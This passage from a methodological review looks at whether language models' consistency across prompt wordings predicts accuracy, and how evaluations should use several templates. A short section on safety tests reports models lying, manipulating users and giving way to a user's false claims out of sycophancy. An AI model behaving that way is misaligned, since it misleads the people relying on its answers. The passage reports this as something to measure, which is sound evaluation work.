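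A scoring fault could explain the correlation for the smaller models. The program may have recorded the same option every time for six models, all of them in this group. If so, they would have perfect consistency and the lowest accuracy, which would pull the correlation down sharply. The correlation of 0.79 for the larger models has the same problem as the one in *RCScore*, because each point is one model on one of six benchmarks. Qwen 2.5-72B's accuracy ranges from 74% on a reading test to 95% on a science test, a wider range than that of the larger models' overall averages. Models were also less consistent than usual on the reading test, so differences between benchmarks probably contribute to the correlation.

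*Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models* (Hariprasad, 2026) provides a clearer case of consistent errors. Five small models answered 200 questions from each of three medical benchmarks at temperature 0. Each question was asked in five styles: original, formal, simplified, role-play (with the model as a doctor), and minimal framing. Consistency was the average share of the five responses that gave the most common answer.

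| Model | Consistency on the three benchmarks | Accuracy on the three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 0.85 to 0.89 | 33.0% to 43.5% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 0.77 to 0.81 | 49.0% to 65.0% |

Gemma 2 was the most consistent of the instruction-trained models and the least accurate. On 77 of the 200 questions from one benchmark, it gave the same wrong answer in all five styles. The models could write at most ten tokens, so they had no room to reason. A model that simply favors one letter would also be consistent but inaccurate. The consistency score also includes responses with no recognizable answer. A fifth model, Meditron-7B, gave no usable answer in 99% of its responses on one benchmark, which would count as almost perfect consistency.

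Nalbandyan and colleagues found that more consistent models tended to be more accurate, with clear exceptions. When they varied the prompt on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Llama 3-70B and Llama 3.1-70B were about equally consistent (72.0% and 70.8% of pairs of answers agreed), but Llama 3.1-70B was 6.6 points more accurate. When they changed only the random seed, the smallest model they tested, Qwen 2-7B, was the most consistent on both multiple-choice benchmarks despite its low accuracy.

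### Another measure based on text

Lauriola, Campese and Moschitti (2025), in *Analyzing and Improving Coherence of Large Language Models in Question Answering*, use a measure closer to CRS. They embedded each response and averaged the similarity between a model's answers to five equivalent factual questions. They then added five more rewordings of the question to the prompt to see whether this made the answers more similar and more accurate.

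| Model | Similarity | Accuracy | Similarity with rewordings in the prompt | Accuracy with rewordings in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 81.4 | 15.7% | 84.5 | 17.4% |
| Smaug-72B | 54.5 | 13.9% | 76.0 | 18.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 53.2 | 16.7% | 81.2 | 20.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 43.5 | 5.0% | 61.7 | 5.1% |

With the ordinary prompt, Llama-2-70B was by far the most consistent model, but Mixtral-8x7B was slightly more accurate. Lauriola and colleagues conclude that consistency isn't necessarily related to performance, but four models can't establish that. The correlation between consistency and accuracy among them is 0.61, mostly because Phi-3-mini is last on both measures, and with so few models it could easily be chance.

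Comparing prompts is more informative. All four models became more consistent and at least slightly more accurate, but the size of one gain had little relation to the size of the other. Phi-3-mini gained 18 points of similarity and 0.1 of accuracy, while Smaug-72B gained 21 and 4.5. Phi-3-mini probably lacked the knowledge to answer most of the questions, in which case making its responses more alike couldn't correct them. This fits Wu and colleagues' view that consistency might predict accuracy but is a separate property.

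### A study that could settle the question

Testing this well would mainly require many more models on a single benchmark. If the true correlation is about 0.4, a study needs roughly 47 models for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance threshold. The models should come from many developers, so that no single model family dominates the result. The benchmark should be difficult enough to keep most scores well below 100%, but not so difficult that most are near 0%. MATH-500 suits the models in *RCScore*, but the best models of late 2026 would need a harder benchmark.

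The researchers would then test whether CRS predicts accuracy among models of similar size whose responses are about equally long. A simple version is the regression

$$\text{accuracy}_m = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{CRS}_m + \beta_2 \log(\text{size}_m) + \beta_3\,\text{length}_m + \varepsilon_m,$$

where $m$ is a model and $\varepsilon_m$ is whatever the other terms leave unexplained. The claim requires $\beta_1$ to be clearly above zero. Because developers often don't publish the size of their proprietary models, the test would work best with open ones.

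The study would also need to include repeated responses in the same style, a control that *RCScore* lacks. If similarity between these repeats predicts accuracy just as well as CRS does, varying the instruction style adds no predictive value. Jang and colleagues could start without any new runs by measuring the length of their existing responses and checking whether the link between CRS and accuracy on MATH-500 holds after accounting for length.

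## Does agreement show that a particular answer is right?

Someone who uses a single model needs to know which of its answers to trust, and comparing models doesn't show that. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions, with the instructions for each question written in four styles, and we check whether each model's most common answer to each question is correct.

| | Same answer in all styles | Right among these | Answers differ | Right among these |
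|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 81 (90%) | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| Model B | 70 | 49 (70%) | 30 | 21 (70%) |

Model A is more consistent and more accurate than Model B, but within each model, an answer is just as likely to be right when the styles disagree as when they agree. A user of Model B therefore couldn't use even a solid link between CRS and accuracy across models to decide which answers to believe. Conversely, answers within every model could be more likely to be right when the styles agree, even if the more consistent models were no more accurate. Only results for individual questions can show whether agreement predicts accuracy within a model.

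### What agreement implies

On a question with one correct answer, a model whose answers differ must be wrong at least once, but matching answers can all be wrong. Agreement is therefore only evidence, and Bayes' rule shows how strong it is:

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{agree})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{agree})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{agree} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{agree} \mid \text{wrong})}.$$

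The last fraction compares how often right and wrong answers come with agreement. If it equals 1, agreement is no evidence that an answer is right. This happens when a model always repeats its answer. In the cybersecurity experiment by Patwardhan and colleagues, the older open model Bloom returned an identical response to every repeat of a prompt, so it was perfectly consistent whether or not it was right.

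### An example with 100 questions

Suppose a model answers 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each. It answers 60 correctly in every style. On another 20, it picks the same wrong option every time. On the remaining 20, it picks an option at random, independently for each style. With a single style, it gets 65 questions right on average, because five of the 20 random picks are correct on average.

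Suppose a user accepts an answer only if all four styles produce it. Four guesses all match with probability $4 \times (1/4)^4 = 1/64$, so on average only 0.3 of the 20 guessed questions pass, but all 20 misconceptions do.

| Styles that must agree | Answers accepted | Wrong among them | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 35 | 35% |
| 2 | 85 | 23.8 | 28% |
| 4 | 80.3 | 20.2 | 25% |
| 10 | 80.0 | 20.0 | 25% |

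Requiring agreement across four styles removes nearly all the guesses, but a quarter of the accepted answers are still wrong. Adding more styles doesn't help, because 20 of the 80 questions with a stable answer are misconceptions, and the error rate can't fall below that share. If 76 of the 80 were known answers and four were misconceptions, the same test would leave an error rate of only 5%. A user who sees only that four answers match can't tell which case applies.

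Real models' answers don't all fit into the categories of knowledge, misconceptions and guesses, because a model might favor a wrong answer without always giving it. If it gives that answer 90% of the time, independently for each style, it will still give it for all four styles in 66% of cases.

### How often repeated answers are right

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested whether agreement shows that an answer is right, but used repeated samples rather than different instruction styles. As an assignment, 53 participants in a graduate computer science course tested three OpenAI models from 2025, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. The questions came from GPQA-Diamond, which gives four answer options, and the AIME competition. The participants drew 50 answers per question at temperature 1.0, or 265,000 in total.

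Ding then compared self-consistency, the share of the 50 answers that matched the most common answer, with whether that answer was right. The rank correlation was positive in all twelve combinations of model, prompt type and benchmark, but never strong, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59. It was higher on AIME than on GPQA-Diamond for every model. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guesses rarely match, whereas GPQA-Diamond's four options make chance agreement much more likely.

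The next table shows what happens if someone trusts every GPQA-Diamond answer with at least 80% agreement. The error rates for the remaining answers follow from Ding's other figures.

| Model | Answers with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among these | Wrong among the rest | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 36% | 68% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step by step | 59% | 28% | 62% | 42% |
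| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 65% | 52% |

GPT-4.1's answers agreed with each other most often, but 48% of its high-agreement answers were wrong (95% confidence interval 40% to 56%). Accepting only those answers would have lowered the error rate from 52% to 48%. Agreement was a better guide to correctness for mini, especially when the model was prompted to reason step by step.

Ding concludes that agreement was least reliable for GPT-4.1, the most consistent model. On the questions that both models answered, the correlation was 0.35 for mini and 0.20 for GPT-4.1, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025), and the gap on AIME was larger. But Ding chose this comparison after seeing earlier results. A smaller repeat with 48 questions and a fixed prompt again found that GPT-4.1 was more self-consistent than mini but no more accurate. In that repeat, the difference between the correlations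 was too small to distinguish from chance.

An older study is weaker evidence against relying on agreement than its conclusion suggests. In 2024, Li and colleagues put 100 questions about maternity and infant care to GPT-3.5, five times each. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.32 for multiple-choice questions and 0.42 for written answers. They concluded that there was no direct relationship, but with 100 questions, correlations of this size would be statistically significant. They are also close to Ding's. However, as with comparisons between models, part of the correlation is automatic, because Li and colleagues measured accuracy as the share of the five answers that were right.

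### Why wrong answers agree

In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed Ding's data to find out why so many wrong answers match. They simulated models that draw each answer independently, based on how often the real model gave each answer to the same question in other runs. On GPQA-Diamond, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement found when GPT-4.1's most common answer was wrong. On AIME, it reproduced 59% to 78%. For five newer open models, which the researchers tested themselves, the simulation reproduced nearly all of the agreement.

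Much of the agreement on wrong answers therefore resembles the misconceptions in the example, because the model has a stable tendency to give a particular wrong answer. Drawing more samples from the same prompt measures that tendency more precisely but doesn't correct it.

Some of these preferences are for an option's position rather than its content. Ding took 48 GPQA-Diamond questions and shuffled their answer options twice. GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content in all three orders for only 56% of the questions, and mini's for only 35%. Repeating the original prompt can't reveal this instability because the options stay in the same order.

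Other errors persist when the wording changes. The runners wrote their own prompts, so Ding's data include some variation in wording. On 28% of the GPQA-Diamond questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every runner who tested it on that question, meaning that agreement was at least 80% and no more than 30% of its answers were right. However, an average of only 2.5 runners tested each question with a given model, and Ding suspects that a few of the official answers are wrong.

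A second model's agreement is less reassuring than it seems. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 of the questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on ten of the 14 questions they both missed. Unrelated wrong choices would match on about five. The overlap between GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 was weaker, at six of the 12 they both missed, and could be chance.

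### Agreement when the question changes

*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) tested agreement across changed prompts rather than repeated ones. The researchers gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions from four sets of financial problems. They changed each question in up to ten ways, including paraphrasing it, translating it, reordering the options and adding irrelevant text, and made three versions for each kind of change. For each kind, they scored the agreement between the answers to the original and the three versions, with a score of 1 when all four matched.

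| Agreement score | Cases | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.8 | 20,792 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 2,378 | 801 | 33.7% |
| All | 23,170 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

Agreement is informative here, since answers without it were almost six times as likely to be wrong. High-agreement answers still accounted for 60% of all errors, because they were so common that even a low error rate produced many errors. Each question appears once for every kind of change and model set-up, so the figures don't represent 23,170 separate questions.

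The 5.8% error rate is far below GPT-4.1's 48%, mainly because these models got most of the questions right to begin with. By Bayes' rule, an answer with the same level of agreement is more likely to be right when it comes from a model that is usually right.

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova also argue that a stricter threshold wouldn't help, because the share of answers that were consistent but wrong hardly changed between thresholds of 0.6 and 1. For multiple-choice questions, this is a result of how they score consistency, since one differing answer out of four lowers the score to 0.59 and every threshold from 0.6 upward therefore requires all four to match. A stricter test, such as agreement across twenty versions, might still remove more errors.

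### Does changing the prompt add anything to repeating it?

Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, compared agreement among repeated samples with two measures that change the prompt. One is agreement across paraphrases, and the other is their own Cross-Contextual Consistency (C3), which adds a sentence about the same general topic before the unchanged question. The added sentence should neither reveal nor contradict the answer. For example, they put "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career" before a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019.

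The researchers collected 30 answers without added sentences and 30 with them, then measured how much the distribution of answers changed. For short answers, let $p_a$ be the share of responses that give answer $a$ without the added sentences and $q_a$ the share with them. Apart from a small correction for the number of samples, the score is

$$\text{C3} = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_a (p_a - q_a)^2.$$

Suppose a model always answers 25 to the original question. If, with added sentences, it answers 25 in 80% of cases and 35 in the other 20%, its score is $1 - \frac{1}{2}(0.2^2 + 0.2^2) = 0.96$. If every answer changes from 25 to 35, the score is 0.

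A weakness of the formula is that a model that guesses evenly among four options in both conditions also scores 1, because its distribution of answers doesn't change. Wu and colleagues also tried a simpler version that compares each answer from one condition with each answer from the other. It gives such guesses a score of 0.25, and it worked about as well on the one benchmark where they tested it.

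They judged the measures by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen question the model usually gets right has a higher score than one it usually gets wrong. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table gives averages over 16 models.

| Benchmark | Repeated samples | Paraphrases | Added sentences (C3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
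| MMLU high-school statistics | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| FActScore (short biographies) | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 0.86 | left out | 0.92 |
| SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | 0.79 | left out | 0.82 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.81 | left out | 0.85 |

The table leaves out three paraphrase results because the published values look unreliable. On SVAMP, the AUROC for paraphrases is exactly 0.020 lower than for repeated samples in all 16 models. On the other two benchmarks, the difference varies between models, but for each model it is nearly the same on every metric. Independent measurements would be very unlikely to produce these patterns.

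On the three remaining benchmarks, paraphrases did slightly worse than repeated samples. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because paraphrases sometimes change a question's meaning. C3, which adds sentences but leaves the question intact, had the highest average on all six benchmarks. It beat repeated samples for all 16 models on CommonsenseQA and for 12 of them on the statistics questions. But C3 uses 60 answers per question, so if the comparison used only 30 repeated samples, the extra answers may explain part of the gain.

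The content of the added sentences may not matter much. On SimpleQA, random text from the web gave an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.82 for sentences written by GPT-4.1 and 0.83 for sentences written by a much smaller model.

None of the measures did well everywhere. On the statistics questions, even C3 was only slightly better than chance, and Wu and colleagues found a group of these questions on which the models' answers were stable but usually wrong. Wu and colleagues didn't test instruction styles. Changing the style also doesn't change the problem itself, but no one seems to have tested whether agreement across styles identifies right answers better than agreement across repeated samples does.

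### Choosing which answers to check

Agreement is most useful for deciding which answers a person should check first. In the financial experiment, about 10% of the answers had low agreement, and these contained 40% of the errors. A reviewer who checked the same number of answers at random would find about 10% of the errors.

Agreement also compares well with asking a model how confident it is. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found that agreement among samples was the most informative single signal it measured. Agreement had about twice the resolution of stated confidence, meaning that it more sharply separated answers with different chances of being right, but it required about ten times as much computation.

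### Spending extra computation

Agreement can also show when to stop sampling. Ding simulated a rule that stops once enough answers match. The rule needed an average of 19.8 samples instead of 50, and the majority answer was wrong no more often. This works because the rule only has to predict which answer will be the majority, not whether that answer is right.

Using disagreement to trigger a second attempt is less certain to help. Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, gives a formula for the gain. Let $f$ be the share of answers that the system flags and $e$ the share of flagged answers that are wrong. Let $r$ be the chance that a new answer corrects a wrong one, and $h$ the chance that it spoils a right one. Accuracy then changes by

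$$f\,[\,e r - (1-e)h\,].$$

In the example with 100 questions, disagreement between the four styles flags 19.7 questions, all of them guesses, of which 75% are wrong. If the same model guesses again, $r$ is 0.25 and $h$ is 0.75, so the expected gain is zero. If a better model that solves 60% of these questions answers them instead, $r$ is 0.6 and $h$ is 0.4, so the expected gain is about seven correct answers. The 20 misconceptions stay wrong in both cases because the system never flags them.

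In Sethi's experiments with the small model Qwen2.5-3B, agreement across reworded prompts separated right from wrong outcomes almost perfectly (AUROC 0.99). Yet acting on that agreement took more than four times as many model calls and changed no outcomes. Ding found a similar problem when simulating a system that passes low-agreement questions to a larger model. The system reached at most 36% accuracy, compared with 40% when GPT-4.1 mini answered everything, because the larger model was no more accurate.

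### Accepting answers without a check

Agreement alone is a poor reason to accept an answer unchecked. Among high-agreement answers, the error rate was 5.8% in the financial experiment and 48% for GPT-4.1 on GPQA-Diamond, and a user without the correct answers can't tell which rate is closer to their own. Errors in high-agreement answers are also likely to recur whenever someone asks the same question. In a medical case study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that greater self-consistency was associated with greater vulnerability to clinician-confirmed mistakes, after adjusting for benchmark performance.

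Zhang, Gondara and Novikova recommend measuring the error rate on a small set of questions with known answers before relying on agreement in a new field. This check is informative only if it includes a reasonable number of accepted answers. If 6 of 100 accepted answers are wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate still runs from about 2% to 13%.

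## How should an evaluation use more than one phrasing?

A benchmark score from one template estimates how often a model solves a certain kind of problem when the instruction has that exact wording. Most users need the model's average accuracy over all the wordings they might reasonably use. If a model solves 350 of 500 problems, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 66% to 74%, which accounts for the choice of problems but not the choice of template. Repeating the same prompt doesn't fix this. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners, points out that agreement between such runs supports conclusions only about that prompt and that model.

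Adding problems makes the interval more misleading. Suppose accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 points across templates. With 500 problems, the 95% interval contains the average over all templates about 84% of the time. With 14,000 problems, roughly the size of MMLU, the interval is so narrow that it contains that average only 29% of the time.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found the same pattern when an LLM judge scored matches from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' responses. With one judge and one prompt, the intervals were reasonable for 100 matches, but for 2,000 matches they contained the target only 78% of the time. These intervals did not account for variation from the choice of judge or the wording of the prompt.

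### From one template to hundreds

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) made an early large-scale case for using many templates. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo write about 5,000 instructions for 25 tasks, some by rephrasing the original and others by first describing the task. They checked all of them by hand and kept 90% for LMentry, a set of simple word tasks, and 84% for the harder BIG-bench Hard. That left roughly 150 to 220 templates per task, which they ran on up to 16 open models.

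The templates often disagreed about which models were best. Kendall's W, which is 1 if every template ranks the models identically and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated, was between 0.27 and 0.54 on the LMentry tasks and between 0.63 and 0.87 on BIG-bench Hard. Mizrahi and colleagues also stress that 15 of the 25 tasks had a pair of templates with mostly opposite rankings. That is weaker evidence, because 150 templates form more than 11,000 pairs, and the most extreme of so many pairs is bound to show strong disagreement.

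In one of their examples, Falcon-7B's accuracy fell from 81% to 19% when the instruction to write a word that does not "contain" a given letter said "have" instead. The percentages fit a test of only 26 problems, one per letter, which would mean that correct answers fell from 21 to 5. A drop that large is hard to attribute to chance. Smaller differences in the same list, such as 77% against 54%, amount to six problems and could much more easily be due to chance.

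Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the right way to summarize accuracy across phrasings depends on the purpose of the evaluation. They recommend the average for developers reporting on a new model, and the maximum for a company that will build one fixed template into a product. For platforms with many uses, they multiply the maximum by one minus the gap between the maximum and the average. On a rhyming task, Vicuna-13B had a maximum of 0.74 but an average of 0.15, so its combined score was 0.74 × (1 − 0.59), or 0.30.

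An evaluation that reports the best template's score should measure that score on new problems, because the highest score on the original problems is probably partly luck. If 100 templates are equally good, and any two of them lead to different outcomes (one right, one wrong) on 9 of 100 problems, the best score will be about 5 percentage points above the average by chance.

Running 100 templates on all of MMLU would take 1.4 million responses. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduce a method called PromptEval that needs about 2% of them. It runs each template on a small share of the questions, arranged so that every template and every question appears about equally often. It then fits a model from educational testing, known as the Rasch model:

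$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_t - \beta_p)}},$$

where $\theta_t$ is how helpful template $t$ is and $\beta_p$ is how difficult problem $p$ is. The fitted values fill in the combinations that nobody ran. More elaborate versions also use features of the templates, so that results for one template inform the estimates for similar ones.

PromptEval estimates the distribution of scores across templates. The median is the score for a typical wording, and the 5th percentile is the score someone unskilled at writing prompts might get. On three benchmarks, its estimates were accurate with as many evaluations as two to four single-template runs, although the extremes needed more data than the median.

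DOVE, a dataset that Habba and colleagues published in 2025, covers a wider range of changes. According to Sadrieh, it varies delimiters, answer labels, instruction wording and worked examples together. Varying them together can reveal, for example, a wording that fails only with numbered options, but the number of prompts grows quickly, since four versions of each of four features make 256 prompts.

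In 2026, several researchers began measuring how much of a score's uncertainty comes from wording. In February of that year, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published related guidance, a report on statistical models for AI evaluation. According to Messing, the report distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own problems from accuracy on the wider class of problems they represent, and it splits the variance of results into variance between problems and variance within each problem. The variance within each problem can include the effect of wording only if the evaluation varies the wording.

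### Splitting up the variance

Suppose an evaluation runs $T$ templates on $P$ problems, $R$ times each. The variance of its average score is

$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_P^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_{TP}^2}{TP} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{TPR}.$$

Here $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance between the templates' true average accuracies, and $\sigma_P^2$ is the variance in difficulty between problems. The interaction, $\sigma_{TP}^2$, is large when a template helps on some problems and hurts on others, and $\sigma_R^2$ is the variance between repeated runs. Messing uses a longer version with terms for the temperature and the judge.

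In a hypothetical example, a model solves 70% of 500 problems, and its score varies across templates with a standard deviation of 2 points. If we ignore the interaction between templates and problems and the variation between reruns, the choice of problems contributes a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 500}$, or 2.05 points. The standard error of the score is then $\sqrt{2^2 + 2.05^2} = 2.9$ points with one template and $\sqrt{2^2/10 + 2.05^2} = 2.1$ points with ten. The table extends the calculation to other designs.

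| Templates | Problems | Responses | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 14,000 | 14,000 | 2.0 |
| 10, all used on every problem | 500 | 5,000 | 2.1 |
| 10, one used on each problem | 500 | 500 | 2.1 |
| 10, one used on each problem | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1.2 |

With only one template, the standard error stays at 2 points or more, however many problems are used. Dividing the problems among ten templates lowers the error without requiring more responses. Mizrahi and colleagues used this method to estimate the average accuracy of four OpenAI models, which would have been expensive to test on every template. They drew a random template for each problem and repeated the procedure 20 times.

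Running every template on every problem takes ten times as many runs and is only slightly more precise. In the template experiment by Hua and colleagues, two templates led to different outcomes on at most about 9% of the questions. At that rate, the interaction between template and question, together with variation between reruns, makes up about a fifth of the variance of a single answer. Averaging over ten templates shrinks that part too, and the standard error falls from 2.1 to 1.9 points. The main reason to run the full set is to count answer flips.

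The same effect of wording can look small or large, depending on which variance a percentage refers to. In the invented case, differences between templates account for 0.2% of the variance of a single answer but 49% of the variance of a one-template score, because averaging over 500 problems shrinks the variance from other sources. Romanou and colleagues attribute up to half of the variance of single answers to prompt changes, a figure that includes interaction and any noise between runs. Messing found that wording accounted for only 2.7% of the variance of an MMLU average over 200 questions and four templates. The two figures don't contradict each other, and neither can replace a measurement on the benchmark being used.

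Maia Polo and colleagues ran 100 templates on 15 open models using MMLU. The best and worst templates were typically about 10 points apart within a subject, but their average scores over all 57 subjects were much closer. Interaction also helps explain this difference. A subject has about 250 questions. If any two templates lead to different outcomes on 9% of them, the best and worst of 100 equally good templates will be about 7 points apart. Over all 14,000 questions, the same rate of different outcomes produces a gap of less than 1 point. Much of the gap within subjects may therefore come from changes on individual questions that cancel out in the total.

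### When the best wording depends on the problem

Sadrieh measured this interaction directly, using 11 datasets with between 5 and 15 templates each. The calculation compares two gaps. One is the difference in average score between a dataset's best and worst templates. The other is the difference between the best and worst templates on a single example, averaged over all examples. The interaction fraction is

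$$1 - \frac{\text{gap between template averages}}{\text{average gap on single examples}}.$$

In the invented four-problem benchmark used earlier to explain consistency measures, every style scored 50%, but the outcome depended on style for two of the four problems. The gap between averages is 0, the average gap within a problem is 0.5, and the interaction fraction is 100%. If the question style had failed on both of those problems while the other styles solved them, both gaps would be 0.5 and the interaction fraction would be 0%.

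Sadrieh's average was 54%, so a comparison of template averages misses more than half of the gap that appears on single examples. The fraction was between 50% and 90% on ANLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, but at most 21% on HellaSwag, where a few templates did badly on nearly everything. It was also lower in the larger model of each family, falling from 66% to 41% for Qwen and from 57% to 53% for Llama.

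The 54% is a ratio of gaps, not a share of variance, so it can't be used as $\sigma_{TP}^2$ in the formula. It comes from models of 0.6B to 8B parameters that Sadrieh had trained on instructions, scored by word overlap with a reference answer. Greedy decoding removed sampling randomness, but without repeated runs the 54% could still include some rounding noise.

A large interaction means that no single template is best for every problem, which limits how much choosing a better template can help. Sadrieh therefore tried to reduce sensitivity through training, by combining the updates from different wordings so that they didn't cancel out. In the two small models, this nearly halved the variance across templates on single examples, with little loss of accuracy.

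Interaction is also the main weakness of PromptEval. The Rasch model assumes that a template that makes one problem easier makes every problem easier. The method can estimate average scores well if the exceptions cancel out, but it can't identify which problems a new wording would cause the language model to get wrong.

### Comparing two models

A template that lowers every model's score by 5 points doesn't change their ranking. A template affects a comparison only if it favors one model over another. If this advantage varies across templates with a standard deviation of $\sigma_{MT}$ for each model, it adds $2\sigma_{MT}^2/T$ to the variance of the difference between two models' average scores on the same $T$ templates.

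Messing shows how much this can matter on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests models as agents working at a computer's command line. The equivalent of a template there is the harness, the program that supplies the system prompt and tools and runs the model step by step. The advantages that particular harnesses gave particular models had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. With one harness, these advantages alone give the difference between two models a standard error of 4.9 points, so a gap of 9 points could be due to the harness. The leaderboard's published intervals did not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighboring models, but after Messing's correction they overlapped for all 16. A harness changes much more than wording, so the standard deviation for instruction styles is probably lower than 3.5 points.

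Romanou and colleagues report that a single change to the prompts altered the ranking of models in 63% of cases. That figure presumably counts a swap between two nearly tied models the same as a large reordering. The effect on accuracy also depended heavily on the kind of change. For Claude Opus 4.5, the most harmful word-level change, such as typing errors, lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 points over six benchmarks, while the most harmful paraphrase lowered it by 0.4. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the drops were 9.3 and 5.7 points. An evaluation that mixes typing errors and paraphrases therefore measures something different from one that uses only paraphrases.

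### Tests of safety behavior

Developers and regulators also test whether models lie, manipulate users or agree with false claims, often with few scenarios. If a scenario has only one wording, evaluators can't tell whether the model reacted to the situation or to the phrasing.

In a five-day project in 2026, a small team tried to measure the effect of phrasing on 14 models. The prompts tested for honesty, attempts at persuasion, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The team used GPT-4o mini to write 26 variations of each prompt, ranging from typing errors to changes in tone and framing, then ran each original 20 times and each variation 4 times. For almost all the models, rewording the prompt changed sycophancy scores more than repeating the original did. This was less clear on the other two tests.

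The team found no general pattern in these changes. More capable models weren't steadier overall, and deeper changes to a prompt didn't have larger effects than superficial ones. However, presenting a request as hypothetical consistently raised sycophancy, especially in weaker models. That framing arguably changes the request itself, so a different response doesn't necessarily mean the model is unstable.

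The project had only two original prompts each for honesty and persuasion, and three for sycophancy. Its 26 variations can't make up for having so few scenarios. If scores differ between scenarios with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average over three scenarios has a standard error of about 12 points, however many wordings each one has. Many scores were also close to the top or bottom of the scale, where changes are hard to detect. The results are a reason to vary the wording in such tests, but not a reliable estimate of how much wording matters.

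*Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) offers a better controlled comparison. Five models answered questions about images while a user insisted on a wrong answer, using one of five kinds of pressure, such as simply stating the answer, claiming authority, or expressing great confidence. In single-turn tests, the models adopted the wrong answer 58% of the time after a plain statement and 24% after an expression of confidence, averaged over the five models.

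To check whether these differences depended on the exact sentences, Islam and colleagues wrote three more wordings for each kind of pressure. On the log-odds scale, the spread between kinds of pressure was 2.1 times the spread between wordings of the same kind. The plain statement remained the most effective, but the order of the weaker kinds changed with the wording.

If both spreads are standard deviations and the effects roughly follow a normal distribution, a ratio of 2.1 means that comparing two kinds of pressure with one wording each would put them in the wrong order about 14% of the time. Using four wordings each would reduce that to about 7%. The check also covered only some of the questions and left out the multi-turn tests, in which the user applies the pressure after the model has answered, so it can't support the rankings for those tests.

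In some safety tests, the choice of judge model affects scores more than the wording of the judge's prompt. Messing analyzed 141 responses from AILuminate, a test of whether models give harmful answers. Differences between three judge models accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, while the wording of the judge's prompt alone accounted for less than 0.5%. Another 12.4% arose because the same change in wording affected the judges differently. Testing ten wordings with a single judge would therefore have missed the largest source of error.

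### A protocol

These results suggest the following procedure for a benchmark with right and wrong answers.

1. Choose the templates before running any model, and state which changes count as equivalent. Ten is a reasonable number. With four templates, the 95% interval for the standard deviation between them runs from 0.6 to 3.7 times the estimate. With ten, it runs from 0.7 to 1.8 times.

2. Check that every template asks for the same thing in the same answer format. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* treats a prompt that adds a criterion as a different instrument, not a different wording. Sadrieh removed a template that asked what the question "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" was asking for and expected the answer "other location", which no model could guess without knowing the list of categories.

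3. Use the same problems for every template. If two templates lead to different outcomes on 9% of 500 problems, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 1.3 points. With a separate set of 500 problems for each, it would be 2.9 points at 70% accuracy.

4. Repeat some of the runs with nothing changed, using the same decoding settings. The repeats show how many flips would occur without any rewording. They don't have to cover every template.

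5. Check answer extraction separately for each template, by reading a sample of the responses marked wrong. One of Messing's five MMLU templates didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off before they reached an answer. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to wording from 2.7% to 70%.

6. Report the mean over templates, the spread between them, and the flip rate, along with the flip rate between identical runs. The number of problems matters too, since a benchmark as small as AIME can show a 16.7-point gap that is compatible with chance.

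A report on the invented model might give an accuracy of 70% over ten templates (95% interval 66% to 74%) and a standard deviation of 2 points between templates. It might also give how often outcomes differ, which is on 9% of problems between two templates and 2% between two identical runs. The observed standard deviation between templates would be slightly higher, about 2.2 points, because flips on individual problems also change each template's score. Subtracting the variance due to these flips leaves a standard deviation of 2 points.

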